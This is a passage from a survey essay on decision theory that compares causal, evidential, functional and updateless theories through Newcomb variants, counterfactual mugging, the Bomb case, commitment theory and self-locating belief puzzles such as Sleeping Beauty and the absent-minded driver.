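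Leong admits that his scheme is informal and doesn't yet specify when erasure is possible. It also does little to settle the dispute between rival theories. A two-boxer who sees the million will say that its presence is the fact she has most reason to remember. FDT's defenders have to say which facts change with the choice, and Leong has to say which facts to forget, which looks like the same question in a different form.

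### How many votes is one vote?

Exact copies are rare outside thought experiments. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, considers an election in which people who resemble you may vote for your favourite candidate if you do. He asks how many votes you should count beyond your own.

A commenter proposed a small model but didn't calculate the result. An election between Hilary and Obama has ten voters, including you. Either every voter is 60% likely to vote for Hilary or every voter is 40% likely to, with equal probability. If you vote for Hilary, you become 60% confident that the voters lean her way. Each of the other nine is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% likely to vote for her. If you vote for Obama, the figure is 48%. Across nine people, the difference of 4 percentage points adds up to 0.36 expected votes, so an EDT agent would count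 your vote as worth 1.36 votes. With a million voters, it would be worth about 40,000.

This calculation assumes that your vote is your only evidence of how the electorate leans. If you already know that you prefer Hilary, you learn little more about the electorate by voting for her, and nearly all of the extra votes drop out of the calculation, as in the earlier tickle defence. An FDT agent would not count the extra votes at all, because the other voters may favour Hilary for reasons unrelated to how the agent decides.

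Demski gives what he calls the EDT answer, with an adjustment. You ask how strongly other people's decisions correlate with yours, and then how strongly they would correlate if you forgot some of what you know, which usually makes the correlation much stronger. He calls the forgetting ad hoc and doubts that it matters much for voting. Hardly anyone decides their vote on grounds like these, so he thinks that if you do, you should act more or less as if you controlled one vote, though he suspects that this is an underestimate. On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that FDT agents can form voting coalitions, but the coalitions will be small until there are many more FDT agents.

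Demski doesn't say what to forget, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. Two people may also see the dependence between them differently. In a game of Leong's, you and a stranger each choose A or B, and a predictor knows that each of you will choose A after hearing either of two facts. The predictor tells you that the stranger will choose A, and tells the stranger that you will both choose the same. Both statements are true. Without either of you making a mistake, you treat the stranger's choice as fixed, while she treats yours as matching hers.

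The commenter who proposed the voting model likewise doubts that any fact in the world links one person's decision to another's, and thinks the link lies in how we model each other. Part of the reason is that nobody can fully check such a link. Suppose you think a stranger is 60% likely to cooperate if you do and 30% likely if you don't, and you cooperate. You can compare the 60% with how people like her behave when you cooperate, but you can't check the 30%, because that case didn't arise. Someone else might put the second figure at 60% too, which would remove any reason to cooperate, and what the stranger does can't show which of you was right. The gap between your two figures would vanish if you could calculate her choice exactly, so it partly reflects the shortcuts you use for calculations you can't finish.

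Some estimates are still better than others. Two people who disagree can test their shortcuts on questions whose answers they can check and trust whichever does better, though they have to assume that it will also work on this question. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that EDT agents would go to a little trouble to get evidence about whether a correlation is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile. But he notes that some kinds of evidence would predictably leave them with very small correlations, and he doesn't claim that they would want evidence of that kind. An EDT agent may therefore prefer not to find out too much about the people she hopes to cooperate with.

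### Which function are you computing?

MacAskill thinks FDT has a deeper problem because there is no fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means what it means to us, this calculator computes a different function from ours. If a minus sign marks positive numbers in that country, it computes the same function in a different notation. In the same way, he argues, whether a predictor ran your algorithm depends on how you interpret her symbols, so FDT recommends taking one box on one interpretation and two on another.

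MacAskill's calculators are not the best example for his purpose, because both displays would have been different if the sum had been different, whatever the sign means. An FDT agent needs to know whether the prediction would vary with her choice, and the predictor's notation doesn't affect that. His example of the US economy is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a process computes a function if you can match its physical states to the function's steps, and with enough ingenuity you can do this for a great many processes. If some part of the economy happened to match your decision function, you would have to imagine the economy changing whenever you imagined choosing differently.

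A defender of FDT can reply that other people also need facts about computation. Anyone who thinks that a mind is a kind of computation, so that whether an animal suffers depends on what its brain computes, also has to explain why the economy isn't in pain. The problem is therefore not unique to FDT. But this reply gives no rule for excluding the unwanted matches, and it won't persuade anyone who rejects that view of the mind.

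MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line between cases that differ only slightly. Suppose that a lesion causes people to take one box and also mechanically causes the million to be put in it. An FDT agent treats this as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. Now suppose that, instead of the mechanism, a person looks at the lesion and fills the box accordingly, and that she gradually becomes more sophisticated until she is modelling the agent's reasoning. At some point, the FDT agent must switch to taking one box, although the change in her at that point is tiny.

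CDT agents also switch at some point if a correlation gradually becomes a cause. Uncertainty makes the switch less abrupt. Suppose that an FDT agent has credence *r* that the prediction depends on her decision function, in which case it is 99% accurate, and otherwise treats the contents of the box as fixed. She takes one box once *r* passes 1/980, by the same arithmetic as in Kment's repair of CDT. Her estimate of the difference in expected payoff between the two choices changes smoothly as *r* rises. But this covers only uncertainty about where the line is. Even if she knew everything about the person filling the box, she would still need a rule for when inspecting a lesion becomes modelling a mind, and MacAskill is right that FDT has none.

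Many predictors don't model anyone's reasoning. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. As in the eye-colour case, an FDT agent would take both boxes. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks they would then lose much of their original motivation for FDT, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. This objection is stronger against people who adopted FDT because one-boxers get rich than against those who adopted it because of the twin case.

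Even if there are facts about which functions people compute, people can't look them up, because they can't read their own source code, which was one of the problems on Wei Dai's list. If you met your twin in the dilemma, you would have to go by how she talks, what she has done before and where she grew up. This evidence might convince you that the two of you usually make the same choices, but you still wouldn't know whether you make them by the same reasoning.

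## Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

Even an agent who knew exactly which events depend on her choice would have to decide how much weight to give to what she has already seen. The ordinary Newcomb's problem doesn't raise this question, because she can't see what is in the opaque box before she chooses. If the box is transparent, people who agreed on taking one box in the ordinary problem can disagree about whether to take one or both.

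### Seeing the million

In the transparent version, you can see whether the million is in its box before you choose. The predictor put it there if she expected you to take only that box on seeing it full, and she is right about this 99% of the time. A policy specifies whether you take one box or both if you see the million and if you don't, so there are four policies.

| If you see the million | If you see an empty box | Average payoff |
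|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

If you choose a policy in advance, you should plan to leave the $1,000 behind when the million is there and to take it when the million isn't. But once you see the million, you know that taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking only the million gets you $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents then take both, while UDT and FDT agents take only the million.

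A small change makes this harder to accept. Suppose the predictor fills the box if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the other box *empty*. The best policy is then to leave the $1,000 if the other box is empty and take both boxes if you see the million. This pays $990,990 on average, compared with $11,000 for always taking both. But one time in a hundred you will see an empty box, take only that box, and get nothing.

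If you can see the million, you can at least say that it is probably there because you are the kind of person who leaves the $1,000. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, you are asked to pay when being the kind of person who pays has gained you nothing. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she gives you $10,000 if she predicts that you would have paid her $100 on tails. On tails, she asks you for the $100. She is honest, you will never meet her again, and she explains all this after the coin has landed tails.

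Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, you are $100 better off if you refuse. If the predictor is imperfect and is right with probability *p* about what you would do, paying is worth $5,000*p* − $50 before the toss and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − *p*), so paying is the better policy when *p* is above 0.505.

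CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay, and UDT agents pay. Someone who evaluates whole policies using her present knowledge also refuses, because she gives heads no weight. To pay, she has to keep giving weight to an outcome she knows didn't happen. The ordinary Newcomb's problem doesn't settle whether a one-boxer should do this.

### Keeping a secret

Few people will ever meet this mugger, but Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent game that two ordinary people could play. Alice draws a card, which is High or Low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is High. Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is High. If his real credence in High is *q*, he expects to lose

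*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so Bob does best by stating what he really believes. Alice just wants *p* to be as low as possible.

They play only once, and Alice draws Low. If she shows her card, Bob says 0% and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks. If her policy is to show Low cards, he will know that a card she hides is High, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws High. Her expected loss under that policy is 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents. If she always hides her card, Bob can only say 50%, and she loses 25 cents whichever card she has.

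Once Alice has seen the Low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents and gains her nothing, just as paying the mugger costs $100 and gains nothing. A policy of hiding Low cards would have benefited her if she had drawn High. If she considers only the card she actually holds, she can't keep a secret from anyone who understands her.

Garrabrant thinks, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, that situations like this come up all the time. People accept small social costs to preserve plausible deniability even when they have nothing to hide, because otherwise they couldn't hide anything when they needed to. He adds that poker is all about this. In real life, though, people usually play more than once, so even a CDT agent would have a reason to hide a Low card, to protect her reputation. Alice needs updatelessness only if she won't play again and Bob can still read her.

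### From making a plan to keeping it

The usual argument for paying the mugger starts from something that nearly everyone accepts:

1. Before the toss, paying on tails is the best plan, and you would bind yourself to it if you could.
2. The correct theory of rational choice doesn't give its followers a reason to bind themselves against its own advice. So if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, the act is rational too.
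3. A device for binding yourself only ensures that you do what you planned. Whether you had one makes no difference to which act is rational.
4. So it is rational to pay, even though you never bound yourself.

CDT and EDT agents both accept the first premise, as long as the CDT agent can bind herself before the prediction.

The second premise is more controversial. It requires a property Garrabrant calls *reflective stability*. Garrabrant thinks it is a bad sign for any theory if an agent who follows that theory would rather follow another. But perhaps an agent can want to bind herself without being at fault. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. Each piece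 is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and being expelled is worth −10 to her.

Taking any given piece gives Eve a little more apple, whatever she does with the others, and it can't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many. So she takes every piece and ends up at −9, though she could have had 0 by refusing them all. If she could bind herself in advance to taking only the first ten, she would get 0.999. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve isn't irrational, and that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

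Meacham turns this into a general principle, which he argues we should reject. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. A causalist would welcome the principle because she would gladly have bound herself to one-boxing before the prediction, so her failure to get rich would show only that she had no way to bind herself. Meacham compares the principle to an earlier defence that appealed to *mixed acts*, in which an agent lets a chance device choose for her, and thinks both fail for similar reasons.

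The third premise depends on what binding is. On one conception, an agent who can bind herself has extra options, each of which takes her straight to the end of some plan. Someone without these options is in a different situation, and it isn't obvious that the same act must be rational in both situations. On the other conception, she has extra willpower and carries out whatever she plans. Meacham points out that willpower doesn't help an agent who follows standard decision theory. If she plans to do what the theory recommends at each step, she ends up where she would have been anyway, and if she carries out any other plan, she is no longer following the theory.

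Philosophers who study choice over time distinguish two ways of planning. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want to do later and makes only plans she will carry out. She knows she won't pay the mugger, so she doesn't plan to, but she would bind herself to paying if she could. A *resolute* chooser makes the best plan and sticks to it. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that resoluteness can be rational. Some hold that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan, and others that it is rational to follow a beneficial procedure for deliberating, even when it leads you to act against your present preferences. These arguments work best for someone who actually made a plan. The mugger's victim may never have thought about coins and predictors before hearing the explanation, so she may have no plan to keep.

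Under Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, you should do what you would have bound yourself to do, even if you never made a plan. He defines a *comprehensive strategy* as a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem. A decision problem consists of your current credences, your utilities and the acts available to you. A comprehensive strategy is close to a policy in UDT, and the two theories give much the same verdicts. But cohesive decision theory has causal and evidential versions, and neither requires you to think of yourself as an algorithm. So you can be updateless without accepting FDT's account of dependence, as Garrabrant's separate axes would suggest.

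Demski has recently defended the updateless answer by defining a decision problem as a situation into which you could put different decision procedures to see how each does. In the transparent Newcomb's problem, procedures that leave the $1,000 earn far more on average. On another view, a decision problem consists of what an agent believes and can do at a single moment, and it is then hard to fault CDT's advice to someone who can already see the million, which is to take the $1,000 as well. Demski also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with some shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't make one of those decisions undermine another.

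A fair comparison requires the problem to give agents accurate beliefs, but it is unclear how strict this condition should be. The predictor may work by imagining you in front of a full box. If this imagined version of you is allowed to be certain that the million is real, updateless procedures do best. But if even imagined agents must have accurate beliefs, the imagined version has to know that it might be imaginary. An agent who updates can then often find the right answer by taking that possibility into account. Demski leans towards the looser condition because it covers more cases, but says he could come to think that the two are equally general.

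### The bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a case designed to make the updateless answer look bad. You are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor left a note explaining that she put the bomb in Left because she predicted you would take Right. If she had predicted Left, both boxes would be empty. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion.

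FDT recommends taking Left. Suppose avoiding this death is worth *L* dollars to you. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Right costs $100, while a policy of taking Left costs *L* × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, because the predictor then puts a bomb in Left only if she makes a mistake. Left is therefore the better policy unless *L* is more than 10²⁶. But in this case you choose after seeing the bomb.

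MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: if you are certain what each of your options would get you, you should choose the one that gets you the most. FDT violates this principle in Bomb, but it also does so in the transparent Newcomb's problem, where the FDT agent turns down a certain $1,000. A UDT agent violates it by paying the mugger. Anyone who accepted those verdicts has already rejected the principle, so Bomb is not a new argument against her view, although the agent now loses her life rather than $1,000.

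*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that Bomb is a point in FDT's favour, because CDT and EDT agents pay $100, while FDT agents pay nothing and almost never find a bomb. On this view, taking Left makes the situation MacAskill describes virtually impossible. This is a good reason to want to be someone who takes Left, but it doesn't answer the objection of someone who is looking at the bomb, because the case stipulates that this unlikely situation has occurred.

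Schwarz has the same reaction to a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer wants $1 to keep quiet. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers don't target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. But he admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

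Schwarz also points out that if you compare people in the same situation, CDT agents do better, losing $1 instead of their reputations, or $100 instead of their lives. FDT agents do better only if you also count how often each kind of agent gets into these situations. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count this, at least when an agent's own dispositions are responsible. But then the result depends on whom the agents meet. If someone offered good options to CDT agents and bad ones to FDT agents, an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. He adds that an engineer who wanted an agent that resisted blackmail could build a CDT agent and make it proud, so that it would rather be ruined than pay. A one-boxer who wants to judge theories by their results must therefore say which results to compare. She didn't have to in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because everyone in it sees the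 same thing.

Seeing the bomb is also strong evidence that you will take Right. Suppose you had been 99.9999% sure that you would take Left. The odds were then about a million to one in favour of Left, but a bomb is 10²⁴ times as likely if you are going to take Right. After seeing it, you should put the odds at about 10¹⁸ to one that you will take Right. A commenter on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* wrote a similar ending for the story, in which a devoted follower of FDT sees the bomb, concludes that the predictor knew her resolve was weaker than she thought, and takes Right. As with other agents who predict themselves, this argument is about what she will do and doesn't settle what she should do.

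### A separate theory of commitment

In his July 2026 *Reframing* post, Elias Schmied proposed a way to end the stalemate. Decision theory would go on studying which acts are rational, and a separate *commitment theory* would study how to make our future selves act irrationally when this would be good for us. CDT and EDT would compete within decision theory, and the question of how updateless to be would belong to commitment theory.

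Schmied invites readers to make the "great commitment": to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. People who make it act as FDT agents do. They pay drivers who rescued them from the desert in expectation of payment, they refuse blackmail, and they take Left in the Bomb case. But they don't have to claim that a past event depends on their choice or that taking Left is rational. The person in the Bomb case takes Left because she is loyal to her past self, even though she knows it is a terrible choice in her current situation. Schmied thinks such loyalty is at least psychologically possible, because people already show it in small ways, such as getting up early because they told themselves to the night before.

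Wei Dai objected that this gives up the word "rational" too soon. He would like a theory on which you always do what is rational, and he doesn't want to give up on one until someone has ruled it out. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that this approach would make it easier to persuade people now but confuse them more later. He asked whether Schmied had tried it in conversation, and Schmied had not.

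Commitment theory also has trouble with commitments that come too late. Schmied says it is tautological that making the great commitment is good, but this is true only of matters that are still open. Suppose you make it today and then remember that a mugger's coin landed tails yesterday. Committing today to pay her costs you $100 and can't gain you anything. If the great commitment covers this case, its justification must come from how things looked before the toss, and someone who has updated on the coin has no reason to care about that. Schmied recognises a version of this problem and argues that ordinary rules and dispositions fail in situations that nobody anticipated when forming them. He thinks only someone who works out afresh what the right commitment would have been can handle these situations, but a person who reasons this way already accepts updatelessness.

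Schmied doesn't fully believe his own proposal, commitment theory. He offers it as a starting point for discussion and thinks it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid metaphysics, even though avoiding metaphysical claims is what might attract a two-boxer to it. When a reader compared the dispute to the one between act and rule utilitarianism, in which the best rule can require an act that isn't the best, Schmied replied that proponents of FDT and UDT make the stranger claim that the locally irrational act is the correct one. He thinks they are right but haven't properly explained why. In his series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he goes on to argue that the metaphysical claims they need are true.

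### Which earlier self?

Suppose you accept that you should follow the policy that looked best beforehand. You then have to decide how far back "beforehand" is.

Suppose the mugger draws her coin from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Last week you found out that she had drawn one with two tails. Today she tosses it, gets tails, and asks for $100. Yesterday, paying was a bad plan, because you knew she would never have to give you $10,000. A month ago, the same plan had an expected value of $4,950. Learning about the coin last week only told you the result early, so there seems to be no reason to ignore today's observation but not last week's. The same reasoning applies to whatever you learned before that, until you are back at a prior from before you had learned anything.

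An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Its policy can be to press the red button if a red light comes on and the blue button if a blue light comes on, as a CDT agent's would be. But it never changes the weight it gives to each possible course of events when it compares policies, which makes its prior unusually important. If it gave heads a prior probability of *h*, it pays the mugger when $10,000*h* is more than $100(1 − *h*), which is when *h* is above about 0.99%. An agent that started at 2% will pay and one that started at 0.5% won't. Two ordinary Bayesians can usually expect shared evidence to bring their views closer, but these two agents will still disagree about paying even if they have seen exactly the same things.

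Demski regards this as a real drawback. UDT finds the best procedure for a problem according to the right prior, but the problem doesn't specify that prior, so the agent must already have one. CDT and EDT agents need only their current beliefs (and, for CDT, beliefs about causes). He thinks the drawback is minor for an agent like AIXI, which has a prior by definition. It is much harder to say what a person's prior is, or which mathematical truths it should include.

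Demski has also sketched a compromise in which an agent can be unsure what it cares about. An agent that cares only about what happens in the actual world learns partly what matters to it when it learns how the coin landed, so it may refuse to pay. An agent that cares equally about both outcomes of the toss should pay. Demski says he hasn't worked out the details. If he is right, the correct degree of updatelessness depends on an agent's values, and no theory of rational choice can set it for everyone.

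### What nobody thought of

Even a well-chosen prior may leave out some possibilities. Demski and Garrabrant warn that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A Bayesian prior contains all the possibilities from the start, but an embedded agent has to be able to think of new ones, so its earlier self didn't know enough to make every decision for it.

*Open-minded updatelessness* is an attempt to allow for this. When an agent thinks of a possibility that its prior left out, it constructs a new prior, roughly the one it would have had if it had thought of that possibility from the start. It then follows the policy that looks best under that new prior. After hearing the mugger's explanation, someone who had never heard of predictors could therefore give heads and tails equal weight and pay.

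New ideas are hard to separate from new evidence. Learning that predictors exist counts as a new idea, and learning that the coin landed tails counts as evidence. But people often get both at once, and how plausible a new idea seems to them depends on everything they have learned since setting their original prior. Using all of that to construct the new prior amounts to updating after all, while using none of it may leave them with no basis for assigning any probability. Supporters of the approach point out that an agent can stop following its policy if it thinks of a specific way that continuing would do harm. Without such a reason, they say, it would be arbitrary to assume that continuing is a mistake.

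*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, by Cole Wyeth, argues that extreme consistency can conflict with learning, and treats UDT as an extreme case. A perfectly updateless agent never regrets an earlier plan, but it can't improve on the basis for planning it started with. This weakens the second premise of the argument for paying, which is that an agent's wish to overrule its later self is a sign that its theory is defective. The wish may instead reflect the fact that the earlier self sometimes knows less than the later one.

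### When the coin is a digit of pi

The mugger's coin could have landed either way. Suppose she looks up the trillionth digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is odd, she asks you for $100. If it is even, she gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been odd. Before you know the digit, you think odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying seems worth the same $4,950. Then you calculate the digit and find it is odd.

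An agent with an ordinary Bayesian prior won't pay, because that prior assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth, including that this digit is odd. An agent whose prior left this uncertain would pay. Calculated with the second agent's prior, the first agent's policy has a lower expected value, and it isn't obvious how much mathematics a prior should include. Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem *logical updatelessness* and list it among the open problems of decision theory.

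To pay the mugger, you also have to imagine that the digit is even, which is a logical counterfactual like the ones FDT relies on. According to *In defense of open-minded UDT*, it is unclear whether someone in the imagined case could correctly discover that the digit was even. She could seemingly do so by calculating it, but the same calculation really gives an odd digit. For her to get an even one, either arithmetic must work differently in the imagined case or she must make a mistake.

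Garrabrant's second obstacle shows how hard it is to get a learning agent to behave this way. His agent is again a logical inductor that repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10, but now each round it also knows a new bit *b*, which is 0 or 1. A far more powerful predictor doesn't yet know *b* and considers both values equally likely. If *b* is 1, the agent gets a large extra reward *R*, but only if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had *b* been 0.

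Always taking the $10 is worth $10. Taking the $5 when *b* is 0 and the $10 when *b* is 1 is worth

0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × ($10 + *R*) = $7.50 + *R*/2

This is better whenever *R* is more than $5. But the agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time. When *b* is 0, the prediction can't earn it anything, so it has no reason to give up $5. When *b* is 1, it would do better if it were an agent that takes the $5 when *b* is 0, but it can no longer change that. Garrabrant's predictor can foresee the agent's random experiments, so this failure differs from the one that exploration caused in his first obstacle.

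A Bayesian agent could go back to its prior over the bit *b* and choose a policy, but a logical inductor has no such prior. It starts out extremely ignorant and gradually acquires both the structure and the content of its beliefs. It would choose policies badly using its early beliefs, which are wrong about nearly everything, and by the time it has its later ones, it already knows *b*.

Martín Soto, who worked on the problem with Demski, thinks this reflects a trade-off that better design can't remove. Knowing a digit of pi may help you with many other problems, including some you can't foresee. But once your acts depend on the digit, you no longer coordinate with the version of you who would have found a different one. Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't avoid the trade-off, because either the decision depends on the information, in which case you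 have already updated on it, or you made the decision in ignorance. Agents can update on some things and not on others, but Soto sees no general rule for choosing which. Making that choice too early is dangerous when other agents are involved, since they may race to commit themselves before learning about one another.

One natural rule is for an agent to be updateless about what it observes but still use everything it calculates, so that it never has a reason to avoid thinking. It would pay the mugger who tosses a coin and refuse the one who uses a digit of pi. Soto doubts that the distinction between observation and calculation is perfectly sharp, and other agents might not respect it. The rule should also bother anyone who accepted updatelessness because of the argument from binding. Before calculating the digit, an agent that followed the rule would pay for a way to bind itself to handing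 over the $100, so it would fail the same test of stability that CDT and EDT fail with the coin.

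## Not knowing which copy you are

An agent who chooses on the spot, instead of setting a policy in advance for every copy of herself that will carry it out, may first have to consider which copy she is. Her conclusion is a *self-locating belief*, and it can lead her to take one box even if she thinks that only causal consequences count.

### You may be the prediction

Neal argued that a CDT agent should take one box if the predictor simulates her thoughts, because she could be the simulation. Whether she should depends on how likely she thinks that is. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if the simulation takes only that one. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes her to put the million in. If you are the person outside, it costs you $1,000. Let *s* be your credence that you are the simulation. For a CDT agent, one-boxing is better than two-boxing by

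$1,000,000*s* − $1,000(1 − *s*) = $1,001,000*s* − $1,000

One-boxing is better once *s* exceeds 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the figure for even odds, where one-boxing is better by $499,500.

The argument assumes that you could be the simulation, which requires that a simulation exists and that it is conscious as you are. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything she believes will act exactly as she does, even a prediction in somebody's head. Accepting this would extend the argument to predictors who simulate nobody, but a two-boxer has little reason to do so.

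The other assumption is that the simulation cares about the money the person outside receives. If you want money only for yourself, then as the simulation you gain nothing by filling a box you will never open, while as the person outside you gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. So you should take both unless you are certain that you are the simulation.

If both assumptions hold, a CDT agent can take one box without the impossible suppositions that FDT requires. An FDT agent supposes that her choice changes both the prediction and her own act. The CDT agent thinks that she causally affects only one of them but doesn't know which, so she needs a theory of self-location instead of a theory of logical counterfactuals.

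### Counting copies

The best-known puzzle about self-location is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once. On tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? *Halfers* answer one half, because she knew all along that she would wake. *Thirders* answer one third, because on average one waking in three follows heads. In general, thirders weigh each possible world by how many observers in your position it contains, while halfers leave each world's probability unchanged and divide it among the observers in it.

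Cooper and colleagues show that a less accurate predictor can put you in Beauty's position. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, she simulates you and fills it only if the simulation takes one box. She is then right 75% of the time. Halfers assign a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation, and thirders assign 1/3. Both are far above the 1/1,001 threshold, so a CDT agent takes the same number of boxes under either rule.

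Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an absent-minded driver who is sitting in a bar, planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

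He can't plan to take only the second exit. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never does he gets 1. But he can randomise. If he continues with probability *c* at each exit, his expected payoff is

4*c*(1 − *c*) + *c*² = 4*c* − 3*c*²

This is highest when *c* is 2/3. So his best plan is to exit one time in three, which is worth 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. If he followed this plan every night, he would reach the first exit every time and the second two times in three. A thirder is therefore 60% confident that this is the first. Suppose he reconsiders his plan, assuming that whatever probability he picks now will also apply at any exit still to come. His expected payoff is

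0.6(4*c* − 3*c*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*c*)

which is highest when *c* is 1/3. He now wants to exit two times in three, although his preferences are the same and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. If he adopts the new plan, his credence about where he is changes and he will want to revise it again. The only plan he would not revise is to exit with probability 5/9, and that is worth only about 1.19.

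Piccione and Rubinstein show that the conflict disappears if the driver assumes he is choosing only at the exit in front of him and expects to follow the original plan if he reaches another. Leaving the highway then has an expected value of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, he has no reason to depart from his plan.

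This is CDT combined with thirding, and the match is no accident. For any plan, this driver's expected gain from continuing instead of exiting is

(4 − 6*c*) / (1 + *c*)

The numerator is the slope of 4*c* − 3*c*², the plan's value as judged in the bar. The denominator is the number of exits he expects to reach. The slope is zero at the best plan, so he is indifferent between exiting and continuing.

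A halfer who follows CDT has more trouble. Under the best plan, he is 2/3 confident that he is at the first exit, so exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, and he abandons the plan. The only plan he could stick to is exiting about 26% of the time, which is worth 1.316 instead of the best plan's 1.333.

But halfing works well with EDT. A driver who treats his choice as evidence of what he does at both exits can weigh each complete journey by its probability under a plan. Every journey includes at least one exit, so reaching one doesn't change those probabilities, and his calculation is the same as it was in the bar. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) adopts both combinations, thirding with CDT and a form of halfing with EDT, because the plan that is best in advance passes the test under each.

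This makes it hard to choose between the rules by looking at who loses money. Piccione and Rubinstein, who have no firm view about which rule is right, describe a bet that exploits halfers. In Beauty's case, the researchers offer her a bet at every waking that wins her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. A halfer expects to gain 5 cents each time, so she accepts. If the coin landed heads, she wins $1.10, but if it landed tails, she accepts twice and loses $2. But if she treats accepting now as accepting at every waking, she will count the loss on tails as $2 and refuse.

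A thirder who reasons in that way will accept a bet that loses money on average. Suppose a bet wins $1 at each waking after tails and loses $3 after heads. She calculates 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, a gain of 33 cents, and accepts. Yet accepting every time loses 50 cents on average. She has counted the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in the stakes. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, discusses this general approach of turning the puzzle into a decision and checking whether the acts each rule recommends seem reasonable on reflection. The bets test a rule only in combination with a decision theory.

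### When the other party is not a copy

The driver faces exactly the same choice at both exits. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can also endorse the best policy when other people or predictors merely respond to your policy. By "best" they mean the policy with the highest expected value, conditional on following it, so they are trying to make a causal theory endorse an evidential plan.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and has to decide twice. Unless she cooperates both times, she counts as having defected. Dorothea's payoffs are:

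| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Suppose that if Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Theodora would cooperate with exactly this probability if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can then reason as if she were one of seven copies, six of them simulations. A thirder assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. With that credence, CDT can endorse the best policy, which is to cooperate about 88% of the time and is worth about 2.19.

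CDT can also endorse always defecting, which is worth 2.08, or cooperating about 36% of the time, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst policy she could follow. A policy passes the test if its value, as calculated in advance, has no upward slope towards any act. The best policy always passes, but so can one that is only better than its neighbours, or one that is worse than its neighbours, because the slope is also zero at a minimum. The theorems therefore show that a CDT agent who has the right self-locating beliefs and already expects to follow the best policy has no reason to leave it, but not that she would find it.

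Cooper and colleagues prove results for several kinds of dependence:

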